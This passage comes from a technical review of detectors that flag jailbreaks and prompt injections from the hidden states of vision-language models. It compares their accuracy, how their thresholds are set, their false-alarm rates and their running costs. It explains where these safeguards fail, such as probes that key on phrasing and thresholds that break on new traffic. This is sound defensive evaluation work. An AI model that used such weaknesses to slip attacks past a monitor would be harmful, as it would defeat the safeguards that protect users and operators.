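To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless prompts to remove the original structure too.

For probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, the results were:

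| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless replacements let through | Rephrased replacements let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless replacements but far fewer of the rephrased ones. With other combinations of training data, they flagged 63% to 92% of the replacements. On Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and a small neural network made the same kind of mistake, so the SVM wasn't the cause.

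This is strong evidence that phrasing affects the probes, but it doesn't show that harmful content has no effect on them. The replacement procedure also calls for words that look or sound like the originals, and its example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rephrasing may help partly because it turns such odd sentences into ordinary ones. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts would be a useful additional test, since probes that relied only on phrasing should miss most of the rephrased versions.

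Trigger words caused a separate problem. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, whose wording sounds harmful.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which used only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Most of these classifiers were more than 95% accurate within the original collections. Wording is therefore enough to distinguish these collections, so a probe's high accuracy on them isn't evidence that it detects harm. But the classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that the probes use the same words.

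When asked to identify harmful requests, Gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in four collections. The probes' weakness therefore seems to come from how they learn from the hidden states, or from what those states contain when the model hasn't been asked to judge the prompt.

Asking a model to identify attacks may work less well for images than for text. In Azov and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-Mini missed 7% of the text jailbreaks and 1% of the text injections, but 33% of the FigStep image jailbreaks and 23% of the image injections. Newer models may do better.

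### Does the same problem affect nearest-neighbour detectors?

Wang and colleagues tested neither images nor nearest-neighbour methods, so their figures don't apply directly to KCD or SALLIE. But both detectors also use last-token representations. In their two-dimensional plots, Wang and colleagues found that the harmless replacements lay close to the original harmful prompts. If the replacements are also close to those prompts in the full space, most of their nearest neighbours will be harmful, and both detectors will flag the replacements.

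One advantage of a nearest-neighbour detector is that a developer can store harmless replacements alongside the harmful originals, which adds harmless neighbours in the region where the errors occur. A linear probe has a single boundary and may not be able to fit both groups. KCD's learned projection might also need retraining.

RCS may be particularly prone to learning style because its dataset penalty trains the projection to separate the training sources. Removing that penalty lowered AUROC, so separating the sources helped on the test data. The penalty may have helped by keeping unfamiliar harmless inputs away from attacks, as Hua and colleagues intended, or because the test sources share stylistic features with training sources of the same class.

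SALLIE's reference set is better balanced for prompt injections. It includes equal numbers of harmless texts and injections from PIShield's data, and its image injections come from a web-agent benchmark that also supplied 948 harmless images. A detector therefore can't separate injections from harmless inputs just by recognising their source. The stored jailbreaks have no harmless counterparts from the same collections, so SALLIE could still recognise them partly by their style.

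### How much of the RCS test controls for style?

XSTest is the clearest check on style in the RCS test, because its harmful and harmless prompts are written alike. But it has little influence on the overall AUROC. The test has 900 × 1,000 = 900,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input, and in only 200 × 250 = 50,000 of them, or 5.6%, do both come from XSTest. A detector that ranked these pairs at random and all others perfectly would have an AUROC of

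1 − 0.056 × 0.5 = 0.972

KCD's AUROC is lower than this on Qwen and InternVL3, so it could have achieved those results without separating harmful from harmless XSTest prompts at all. On LLaVA, KCD's AUROC of 0.977 implies an AUROC of at least 0.59 within XSTest, and the minimum for MCD is 0.75. These are all worst cases, and the actual figures could be much higher.

FigTxt also supplies both harmful and harmless prompts, which account for another 12% of the pairs. KCD's average AUROC within XSTest and FigTxt together must be at least 0.87 on LLaVA. This is stronger evidence that KCD doesn't only recognize which source a prompt came from, although the harmful and harmless prompts in FigTxt may differ in wording more than those in XSTest.

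KCD raised roughly 101 false alarms on LLaVA. Even if all of them had been among the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, its false positive rate on those prompts would be about 40%, at the bottom of the 40% to 80% range that Wang and colleagues found for the probes. KCD therefore probably relies less on trigger words than most of those probes, at least on LLaVA.

There is no equivalent check for images. All the harmless test images come from VizWiz and all the harmful ones from VAE or FigStep. A detector could separate the two groups based on lettering, unusual pixels or the accompanying prompt.

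### The case for a signal of harm

Hua and colleagues respond to the "false sense of security" argument in their review of related work. They say earlier studies of hidden states tested single attack patterns, used small datasets with little variety in the harmless inputs, and focused mainly on text-only models. They describe their own test as more demanding because it covers several attack types, includes both text and images, and uses unseen datasets.

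This answers part of the criticism. KCD and MCD did much better on new datasets than Wang and colleagues' probes, and their more varied training data may be one reason. A shortcut such as telling questions from instructions works less well when a detector is trained on six sources instead of two. But a controlled experiment is still needed, because Hua and colleagues didn't test RCS on prompts that combine harmful phrasing with harmless content.

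They also argue that a detector needs the backbone's internal states, because a classifier using FLAVA's general-purpose vectors did badly on the same test. The JailDAM-RCS result weakens this argument, because that detector uses CLIP, another general-purpose encoder, yet its AUROC of 0.915 is slightly higher than that of HiddenDetect, which uses LLaVA's own hidden states. A detector can therefore do well on this benchmark without access to the backbone's safety training. The backbone may explain the remaining gap between JailDAM-RCS and MCD, but the two also use different scoring methods.

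The layer tests offer some evidence that the detectors respond to harm and not only to style. KCD and MCD tended to work best in the layers that most clearly separated SGXSTest's nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts. However, middle layers may represent many things better, including style, and unpaired prompts produced a similar ranking of the layers.

A more direct test would turn harmless requests, such as how to bake bread, into FigStep images and pair them with the usual written prompt. If a detector flagged these as often as the harmful versions, it would be recognising the format. If it let most of them through but still caught the harmful versions, that would be good evidence that it recognises harmful content in images.

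An attacker who knows how a detector works may also design inputs to evade it. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but neither they nor Azov and colleagues test their detectors against such an attacker.

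## How is the alarm threshold set, and does the false-alarm rate hold in use?

KCD and SALLIE compare each input's score with a threshold. Developers usually choose this threshold using validation data, which are labelled inputs separate from the reference set and the test data. The resulting false positive rate is only reliable for harmless inputs similar to those in the validation data. In tests by Azov and colleagues, SALLIE's false positive rate reached about 100 times the limit they had set, and KCD's reached more than 300 times that limit.

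### Two rules for choosing a threshold

Hua and colleagues hold back part of RCS's training data and choose the threshold that maximises a weighted mix of balanced accuracy and F1 on that data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs let through. Azov and colleagues, who followed the released code, give the weights as 0.8 for balanced accuracy and 0.2 for F1. For SALLIE, they use a stricter rule and choose the threshold that misses the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs.

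The two rules can lead to very different detectors. Suppose a detector has two possible thresholds, and the validation data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | FPR | RCS's mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 0.93 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 0.79 |

RCS's rule selects the low threshold and SALLIE's selects the high one. Balanced accuracy weights a percentage point of missed attacks the same as a percentage point of false alarms. If a service receives 1,000 harmless inputs for every attack, this means accepting 1,000 more false alarms to catch one more attack.

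SALLIE's threshold also depends on very few inputs. The validation data contain 14,292 harmless texts, so at most 14 may be flagged. They contain 1,000 harmless images, so at most one may be flagged. The harmless image with the second-highest score therefore effectively sets the threshold.

### How much of SALLIE has to be adjusted for each model?

Azov and colleagues compared three ways of configuring SALLIE:

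- **Shared settings.** All backbones use the same number of neighbours, number of dimensions, relative range of layers and threshold, with one set of values for text and another for images.
- **Threshold only.** The developer keeps the shared settings but chooses a new threshold for each backbone.
- **Full calibration.** The developer chooses everything separately for each backbone from 175 combinations of neighbours, dimensions and layers, each with its own threshold.

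They selected the shared settings using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, and kept Gemma-4 out of the selection to test whether the settings would work on a new backbone. The F1 scores on test data were:

| Backbone and input | Shared settings | Threshold only | Full calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
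| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

SALLIE's F1 on Phi-3.5 images nearly doubled when only the threshold changed, from one shared with Gemma-3 to one chosen for Phi-3.5. The shared threshold had to keep false alarms within the limit on both models. For images, Gemma-3 needed a threshold of about 0.90 and Phi-3.5 only 0.68, so the shared value was 0.90. Many attacks on Phi-3.5 scored between these two values, so SALLIE missed them with the shared threshold.

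The Gemma-4 results are the best evidence that the other settings can carry over to a new model. A developer would still need labelled validation data to set the threshold, and would have to run the whole reference set through the new model because its hidden states differ from those of other models.

SmolVLM2 gets its highest F1 on text with shared settings, but probably also many more false alarms. The shared threshold of 0.70 is much lower than the 0.97 that came closest to keeping false alarms on text within the limit. The F1 score is misleading here because false alarms barely lower it when most test inputs are attacks.

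### Why can full calibration do worse?

On the validation data, full calibration can't do worse than adjusting the threshold alone, because its 175 combinations include the shared settings. But on the test data, it did worse in two of six comparisons, slightly for Gemma-3 on text and more seriously for Phi-3.5 on images.

For Phi-3.5 images, full calibration selected a threshold of 0.06. This met the false-alarm limit because at most one of the 1,000 harmless validation images can have had more than about five harmful neighbours among its 88 votes. But the validation images all came from one collection of questions gathered through web search, while the harmless test images came from other collections. Many more of the test images had enough harmful neighbours to be flagged. With the shared settings and a threshold of 0.68, SALLIE flagged none of the harmless test images.

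Searching many combinations of settings also favours those that happen to suit the validation data. Choosing settings that work on two backbones gives some protection, since a lucky result on one is less likely to recur on the other. A developer could get similar protection by taking harmless validation inputs from several sources and rejecting settings that fail on any source.

### The 0.1% limit did not hold on test data

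These are the false alarms on the test data:

| Backbone and input | Threshold only | Full calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, text | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 36 of 600 (6.0%) |
| Gemma-3, images | 0 of 460 | 0 of 460 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0 of 460 | 49 of 460 (10.7%) |
| SmolVLM2, text | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 1 of 600 (0.2%) |
| SmolVLM2, images | 1 of 460 (0.2%) | 0 of 460 |
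| Gemma-4, text | 14 of 600 (2.3%) | – |
| Gemma-4, images | 3 of 460 (0.7%) | – |

Gemma-3's false-alarm rate on text is 60 times the limit, and Phi-3.5's on images is 107 times. Azov and colleagues describe the limit as a way to select settings and don't guarantee that it will hold on other data.

The type of harmless input probably explains much of the gap for text. About 98% of the harmless validation texts are multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, while the test texts are application tasks. On Gemma-3, SALLIE flagged 11% of the tasks based on Dolly and 7% of those based on BoolQ, but none of the hotel reviews. The other 250 validation texts are the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound harmful. SALLIE could flag 14 of them, or 5.6%, and still meet the overall limit.

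Even where the table shows zero false alarms, the true rate could exceed the 0.1% limit. If SALLIE flags a share p of all harmless images, the probability that it flags none of 460 is (1 − p)^460. This is 2.5% when p is 0.008, so the 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.8%. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,700 harmless inputs without a false alarm, and those inputs would have to resemble the application's actual traffic.

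### SALLIE and KCD on the same data

Azov and colleagues also ran KCD on their data. They selected its layer and threshold with SALLIE's 0.1% rule and averaged three training runs. SALLIE's figures are for full calibration:

| Backbone and detector | F1 | Balanced accuracy | FPR, text | FPR, images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, SALLIE | 0.84 | 0.85 | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, KCD | 0.81 | 0.80 | 4% | 34% |
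| Phi-3.5, SALLIE | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5, KCD | 0.91 | 0.871 | 32% | 9% |
| SmolVLM2, SALLIE | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2, KCD | 0.18 | 0.54 | 7% | 1% |

On Phi-3.5, KCD has the higher F1 and SALLIE has slightly higher balanced accuracy. On text and images combined, KCD caught about 96% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless inputs, while SALLIE caught 80% and flagged 5%. A higher threshold might bring KCD's results closer to SALLIE's. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false positive rate on the test data and compare the shares of attacks they catch, but the paper doesn't do this.

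KCD's results on Gemma-3 also varied widely between training runs, which the average doesn't show. The three runs had F1 scores of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.65, compared with 0.84 for SALLIE. On SmolVLM2, the runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.42. Azov and colleagues don't claim that SALLIE's advantage in balanced accuracy is statistically significant, but its lower false positive rate on Gemma-3 images is significant against all three runs.

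SALLIE's developers ran this comparison themselves, so it calls for some caution. They searched 175 combinations of settings for SALLIE but kept KCD's number of neighbours at 40, even though their reference set was much larger than the one KCD's designers had used. They did try to make the comparison fair, for example by training KCD's projection on more data than the original used and by also testing KCD with its own threshold rule.

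KCD did no better on false alarms with its own rule, flagging 89% to 94% of harmless images, depending on the backbone. In Hua and colleagues' tests, KCD flagged only 10% to 22% of all harmless inputs at the layers they selected. The backbones and data differed, but neither paper explains so large a gap. An independent group would need to run both detectors to settle which one raises fewer false alarms.

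### Other detectors and judge models

Azov and colleagues tested five other detectors and two commercial language models from 2025 on the same data. They gave each language model an input and asked it to judge whether the input was an attack:

| Method | F1 | Balanced accuracy | FPR, text | FPR, images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0% | 0% |
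| PIShield | 0.70 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| JailGuard | 0.61 | 0.68 | 8% | 13% |
| EEG-Defender | 0.56 | 0.45 | 77% | 53% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.47 | 0.65 | 2% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.21 | 0.47 | 33% | 0% |

(A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as a random-looking string of characters.)

GPT-4.1-Mini, used as a judge, had the best overall results of any method. The judges output only yes or no, so developers have no threshold to set but also can't adjust the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The judges were weaker on images, where GPT-4.1-Mini's F1 was 0.85 and Gemini's was 0.54. SALLIE's F1 on images reached 0.99 with Phi-3.5 and 0.98 with Gemma-4 with only the threshold adjusted.

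PIShield flagged practically every harmless input but still had an F1 of 0.70, which shows how little F1 can reveal about false alarms.

PIShield, EEG-Defender and the perplexity filter also had thresholds chosen to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, so SALLIE isn't the only detector that exceeded its target false-alarm rate in the test. But the test put PIShield and EEG-Defender at a disadvantage, because Azov and colleagues set their thresholds on the same validation data they had fitted the detectors to. A detector usually separates the examples it was fitted to better than new ones, so a threshold chosen this way is likely to be too low.

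### Does a high AUROC mean good detection at a strict threshold?

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic is mostly harmless and suggest that a developer could set RCS's threshold to keep false alarms below 1%. They argue that MCD would still catch most attacks because its AUROC scores approach 0.99. They don't report how many attacks it catches at that threshold.

Their conclusion doesn't follow from AUROC alone. AUROC is the average share of attacks caught over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 1% counts for only a hundredth of that average. A detector that catches no attacks until its false positive rate reaches 1.4%, and all of them from there on, has an AUROC of 0.986, the same as MCD's on LLaVA. If the scores of both classes instead followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 78% of attacks at a 1%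 false positive rate, where the first detector catches none.

Detectors with similar AUROC scores can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that the first version of PromptGuard, a text-only classifier, had an AUROC of 0.987 on English text but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. One version of its successor had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.98, but caught 97.5% at that rate. LoD, the layer-probability detector described earlier, caught none of the MML attacks at a 1% false positive rate, despite AUROC scores of 0.88 to 0.965.

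RCS's own results show that the false positive rate can change considerably while AUROC stays nearly the same. Over 20 training runs on layer 16 of LLaVA, MCD ranked inputs about equally well each time, with a standard deviation in AUROC of only 0.001. But the runs' thresholds produced very different false positive rates, which averaged 15.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The best run had a rate of 2.8%.

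### Tests with real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals against 12 types of text jailbreak. It didn't test RCS or SALLIE, and its four language models are older and text-only. But one detector, MTK, also uses the stored examples nearest the input. At each layer, it ranks all stored examples by distance from the input and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones. If the three nearest harmless examples rank first, third and fourth, the average is 2.7. A standard anomaly detector then flags inputs whose per-layer averages are unusual for harmless prompts.

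They first set thresholds for a false positive rate of 5% on Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training language models. They then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, and set new thresholds using separate ToxicChat prompts. MTK's results were:

| Model | AUROC | FPR on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, new 5% threshold | Attacks caught, new 1% threshold |
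|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

Real prompts triggered two to five times as many false alarms as intended. New thresholds brought the false-alarm rate back to 3–5%, but MTK then missed many more attacks. On Llama-2, the average share of attacks it caught across the 12 types fell from 97% to 57%.

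At the 1% false-alarm target, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model. A simple linear classifier reached 42% on Llama-3 with an AUROC of 0.938, while MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model but caught 17%. A developer who chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer attacks at this target.

Attacks of one type can also have such similar scores that a small change in the threshold determines whether the detector catches few or all of them. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA attacks with a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% with one that flagged 7.6%. An average over attack types hides such jumps.

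### Changing the reference set changes the threshold

A threshold can also become outdated when a developer adds examples of a new attack. In SALLIE, if the PCA stays the same, a new harmful example can raise an input's share of harmful neighbours but never lower it. In KCD, if the projection stays the same, a new harmful example can shorten the distance to the k-th harmful neighbour but never lengthen it. At a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate can therefore rise but not fall. Raising the threshold to compensate may make the detector miss attacks it used to catch.

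Tehabsim and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off in MTK. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA and reset the threshold to 5%. On Llama-3, the share of SAA attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the share of SAA attacks caught fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the other types fell from 47% to less than 10%. MTK scores inputs differently from SALLIE and KCD, so the effect may differ in size for those two. But a developer who updates either detector should still reset the threshold and test again on older attacks.

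### What the rates mean when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The table applies several of the false positive rates above to the 99,900 harmless inputs. The last column assumes that the detector catches all 100 attacks, so it gives the highest possible precision:

| FPR | Where it comes from | False alarms | Highest possible precision |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
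| 10.7% | SALLIE, Phi-3.5 images, full calibration | about 10,700 | 0.9% |
| 6.0% | SALLIE, Gemma-3 text, full calibration | about 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.8% | Upper bound when none of 460 inputs is flagged | about 800 | 11% |
| 0.1% | SALLIE's limit on validation data | about 100 | 50% |

Even a detector that raised no false alarms in its test could therefore raise up to about 800 here, or eight for every attack. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 10.7% would raise more than 100 for every attack, and a service that blocked flagged inputs would turn away about one in nine harmless requests.

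The same arithmetic reverses the F1 ranking of KCD and SALLIE on Phi-3.5. If the traffic had the same mix of text and images as the test, KCD would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks and raise 22,000 false alarms, while SALLIE would catch about 80 and raise 4,900. KCD's F1 would fall from 0.91 to about 0.01, and SALLIE's from 0.87 to about 0.03. SALLIE would score higher because KCD's 16 extra detections come with about 17,000 extra false alarms.

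## What do these detectors cost to run?

KCD adds about 4% to the time the backbone needs to read an input, and MCD about 5.5%. SALLIE adds between a fifth of that time and six times as much, mainly because most of its versions search far more stored numbers.

A language model has to process the whole input in one forward pass before it can produce the first word of an answer. If the backbone is also the model that will answer, this pass is needed anyway, and the detector adds only the steps of shortening the hidden states with a projection or PCA and comparing them with the reference set. These steps still delay the answer. A service could hide the delay by starting to generate the answer during the comparison and holding it back until the detector finishes, but it would then generate part of an answer for every attack it blocks.

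### KCD and MCD

Hua and colleagues timed both detectors on LLaVA, whose forward pass took 638 ms:

| Step | KCD | MCD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned projection | 22.0 ms | 27.8 ms |
| Neighbour search or Mahalanobis distances | 4.0 ms | 7.7 ms |
| Total | 26.0 ms | 35.5 ms |

The projection takes most of the time, although its network is tiny by current standards. A GPU can do the roughly two million multiplications in well under a millisecond, so most of the 22 ms is probably overhead, such as copying the hidden states. Both detectors use the same projection, so the 5.8 ms difference in that row doesn't reflect a difference between the methods. Their scoring times differ by only 3.7 ms.

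The percentages also depend on LLaVA's slow forward pass. Gemma-3 took 174 ms to process 1,000 positions on different hardware, and 26 ms would be 15% of that time.

Both detectors need less than 15 MB of memory. A rough calculation for KCD gives about 11 MB, with about 9 MB for the projection's weights at 4 bytes each and 2 MB for 2,000 stored vectors of 256 numbers.

### SALLIE

Azov and colleagues timed SALLIE's forward pass on four Nvidia L4 GPUs, with inputs of 1,000 positions, and its neighbour search on a 48-core CPU:

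| Backbone and input | Numbers per vector | Layers searched | Forward pass | Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, text | 64 | 17 | 174 ms | 43 ms |
| Phi-3.5, text | 512 | 16 | 292 ms | 420 ms |
| SmolVLM2, text | 128 | 12 | 216 ms | 44 ms |
| Gemma-3, images | 2,560 | 17 | 174 ms | 1,024 ms |
| Phi-3.5, images | 3,072 | 8 | 292 ms | 1,743 ms |
| SmolVLM2, images | 2,048 | 6 | 216 ms | 322 ms |

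The image timings exclude the image encoder and the transfer of data between the GPUs and main memory. The full delay is therefore longer than the sum of the two columns, which is 1.2 seconds for Gemma-3 and 2.0 seconds for Phi-3.5.

KCD's search took only 4 ms because it covered 2,000 vectors of 256 numbers at one layer, or about half a million numbers. For an image on Gemma-3, SALLIE searches 63,928 vectors of 2,560 numbers, or 164 million numbers, at each of 17 layers. SALLIE's search is also exact, so it compares the input with every stored vector.

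Hua and colleagues expect KCD's search to stay fast with a larger reference set because the search is easy to run in parallel. If the 4 ms grew in proportion to the number of examples, a set as large as SALLIE's would take about 130 ms, or 20% of the time LLaVA takes for a forward pass. Part of the 4 ms is probably fixed overhead, so the increase could be much smaller.

Azov and colleagues search all the layers in parallel and conclude that the delay depends on how long one layer's search takes, however many layers SALLIE uses. Their measurements don't quite fit that conclusion. Phi-3.5's text vectors are a quarter as long as SmolVLM2's image vectors, yet searching them took longer (420 ms compared with 322 ms). Phi-3.5 searched 16 layers and SmolVLM2 only six, so the parallel searches may have slowed each other down by sharing the same processor and memory. Simultaneous requests from several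 users could have the same effect.

The search takes equally long for short and long inputs, so it makes up a larger share of the total time for short ones. For an input of 100 positions instead of 1,000, Phi-3.5's forward pass takes 78 ms, and the text search takes more than five times as long.

The delay also adds up when a model acts as an agent and reads many screenshots, a situation where prompt injections are a concern. Checking 50 screenshots one after another with the selected Gemma-3 settings would add about 51 seconds of searching.

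### Where the 10 gigabytes come from

SALLIE's reference set for Gemma-3 images takes up 10.4 GB on disk. The size follows from the number of examples, numbers per vector, bytes per number and layers:

63,928 × 2,560 × 4 × 17 ≈ 11.1 billion bytes

This is 10.4 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, and software often labels it GB). With 64 numbers per vector, the same calculation gives 0.26 GiB, close to the 0.3 GB that Azov and colleagues report for that version. It also matches the reported 3.3 GB for SmolVLM2's text and image sets together. For Phi-3.5 it gives 7.8 GiB, but the paper reports 7.0 GB, a difference with no obvious explanation.

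Shortening the Gemma-3 image vectors to 64 numbers cut the search time from 1,024 ms to less than 50 ms and hardly affected detection.

On Phi-3.5, results were better with a smaller reference set. The image version that uses 512 numbers per vector and 24 layers would need about 2.9 GiB, half as much as the fully calibrated version.

Storing numbers at lower precision might also save space. The backbones ran in 16-bit precision during the timing tests, but the file sizes imply 32 bits per stored number. If the reference vectors also came from 16-bit models, storing the unreduced ones in their original 16-bit format would halve their size without losing information.

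The server loads the reference set once at startup and uses it for all requests. The backbone also needs GPU memory, peaking at 2.7 GB on each of the four GPUs for Gemma-3, but a service that already runs the model provides most of that. Keeping the hidden states for every position and layer of a 1,000-position input takes about 174 MB in 16-bit precision. SALLIE uses only the last position, which takes 87 kB for 17 layers, so software that discarded the rest immediately would need hardly any extra GPU memory.

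### Searching only part of the reference set

A developer who wants to keep long vectors can speed up the search by comparing the input with only some of the reference examples. For one image on Gemma-3, exact search makes about 1.1 million comparisons over the 17 layers. *The Faiss library* (2024), which describes a widely used search library, explains that methods that skip comparisons but still guarantee the exact result are no faster when vectors are long. A faster search therefore has to use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which sometimes misses a true neighbour.

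The most popular search method is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW). *VectorMaton* (2026) describes HNSW as linking each stored vector to others nearby and arranging them in levels. The bottom level contains all vectors, and each higher level contains fewer, with longer links between them. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to a linked vector that is closer to the input. When it can't get any closer, it continues from there on the next level down. A developer can trade speed for accuracy by changing how many candidates the search considers.

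The usual measure of search accuracy is recall@k, which *When More Cores Hurts* (2026) defines as the share of the k true nearest neighbours that the search returns. If SALLIE needs the 11 nearest neighbours and the search finds 10 of them, recall is 0.91.

Approximate search can lose very little recall. In the *Aperon Technical Report* (2026), an HNSW search over 10,000 vectors of 768 numbers had a recall@10 of 0.998 on random Gaussian data and 1.000 on a more structured dataset. The graph took up about 3.1 MB, or 310 bytes per vector. That would add only 3% to the storage needed for Gemma-3's full image vectors, but would more than double the storage needed for vectors of 64 numbers.

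*AQR-HNSW* (2026) describes approximate search as orders of magnitude faster than exact search, but in the context of datasets with billions of vectors. The computation for an exact search grows in proportion to the number of vectors, while for an HNSW search it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The speedup should therefore be smaller with 63,928 vectors.

Azov and colleagues expect approximate search to reduce SALLIE's delay but didn't test it. Approximate search can miss a near neighbour, but this would often do no harm, because the next-nearest example usually has the same label. In KCD, missing one of 50 neighbours means using the 51st, which is only 0.2% farther away than the 50th if the examples are evenly spread in 10 dimensions.

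The risk is greater for a new type of attack with only a few stored examples. If the search misses two of them, it may return harmless examples instead, and SALLIE's score may fall below the threshold. *LEANN* (2025) gives a recall of 0.9 or more as a typical requirement for systems that look up documents for a language model. Average recall could be that high even if the search often missed the few recently added attacks.

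Finding the nearest stored vectors may also be harder for new attacks, because they differ from most of those vectors. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark of 22 search implementations, represents real workloads by including eight datasets whose queries come from a different distribution than the stored vectors. A developer should test approximate search on unfamiliar attacks and count how many of the detector's decisions differ from those made with exact search.

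At SALLIE's current size, PCA is the simpler solution, since reducing each vector to 64 numbers already brings the exact search below 50 ms on Gemma-3. Using a GPU or processing several inputs together might also help. SALLIE's timings are for one input at a time, but Faiss can compute the distances for a large batch as a matrix multiplication.

### Compared with other detectors

JailGuard, which has a model answer eight altered copies of each input, took a median of about 12.9 seconds when Azov and colleagues ran it. HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a list of refusal words, took roughly 77 ms for text and 420 ms for images. It has no reference set to search, and its total time for an image was less than half of SALLIE's search time alone on Gemma-3. If SALLIE used 64 numbers per vector, its forward pass and search would take about 220 ms together, plus the time for the image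 encoder.

These timings are only roughly comparable because the detectors used different models and hardware. JailGuard sent its requests to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a commercial model, while HiddenDetect ran on LLaVA. JailGuard could request its eight answers at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

Using a commercial model as a judge adds a network round trip and requires the model to generate a verdict, and the provider charges for each request. Azov and colleagues didn't measure these charges. SALLIE avoids these charges but needs a server with enough memory, so which option is cheaper depends on how many inputs a service checks and whether the service already runs a suitable backbone.

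### Does blocking attacks save computation?

Hua and colleagues point out that their detectors can save the computation of generating an answer when they reject an input. KCD takes 26 ms per input, so if an answer takes 5 seconds to generate, KCD makes up for its own running time by blocking at least one input in about 190.

Attacks are likely to be rarer than that. With 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, KCD would take 2,600 seconds to check the inputs and save at most 500 seconds by blocking every attack. The actual saving would be smaller, because the model would have refused some of the attacks in a sentence or two. False alarms would save much more computation, but only by turning away harmless users. The main reason to run the detector before generation is to stop harmful answers, since it is unlikely to save as much computation as it uses on ordinary traffic.

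### Moving to a new backbone

A developer who changes the backbone has to rebuild the reference set. At the speeds above, running all of SALLIE's stored examples through the model would take about three hours on Gemma-3 and five on Phi-3.5, plus the time to encode images. It would take less time if the examples were processed in batches or were shorter than 1,000 positions. The developer also has to run the roughly 20,000 validation examples through the model.

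RCS needs less computing time because it uses only 2,000 examples, which would take about 20 minutes to process at LLaVA's speed. Hua and colleagues report that comparing the layers takes less than five minutes. The developer then has to train a new projection and set a new threshold.

In both cases, the developer has to keep the original texts and images, including the harmful ones, as well as the vectors. A provider with several models also needs a separate reference set for each. The sets for SALLIE's three main backbones take up 21 GB in total.

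Fine-tuning the same model changes its hidden states too. Neither paper tests how far a model can change before its old reference set stops working, so a developer would have to recheck the detector after each update.

Adding examples takes few resources by comparison. For Gemma-3 images, each new example adds 174 kB to SALLIE's reference set if full vectors are stored. In KCD it adds 1 kB, but if the developer retrains the projection, every stored vector has to be recomputed from the original hidden states. Keeping those hidden states for all 2,000 examples would take about 33 MB.

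### Who can use them?

RCS and SALLIE need hidden states, so outside developers can use them directly only on open-weight models. Hua and colleagues present this dependence as deliberate, since hidden states let the detector act before the model responds.

Azov and colleagues suggest using a separate open-weight model as a filter for a model behind a commercial interface, but they didn't test this. The filter's forward pass would take extra time. With Gemma-3 as the filter, checking a text of 1,000 positions would take about 217 ms, instead of 43 ms for the search alone. The filter would also need its own GPU memory and, for images, its own image encoder. It could save some time by stopping at the last layer the detector uses. For Gemma-3 text, that layer is halfway through the model, but for images SALLIE uses the final layer, so the filter would have to run in full.

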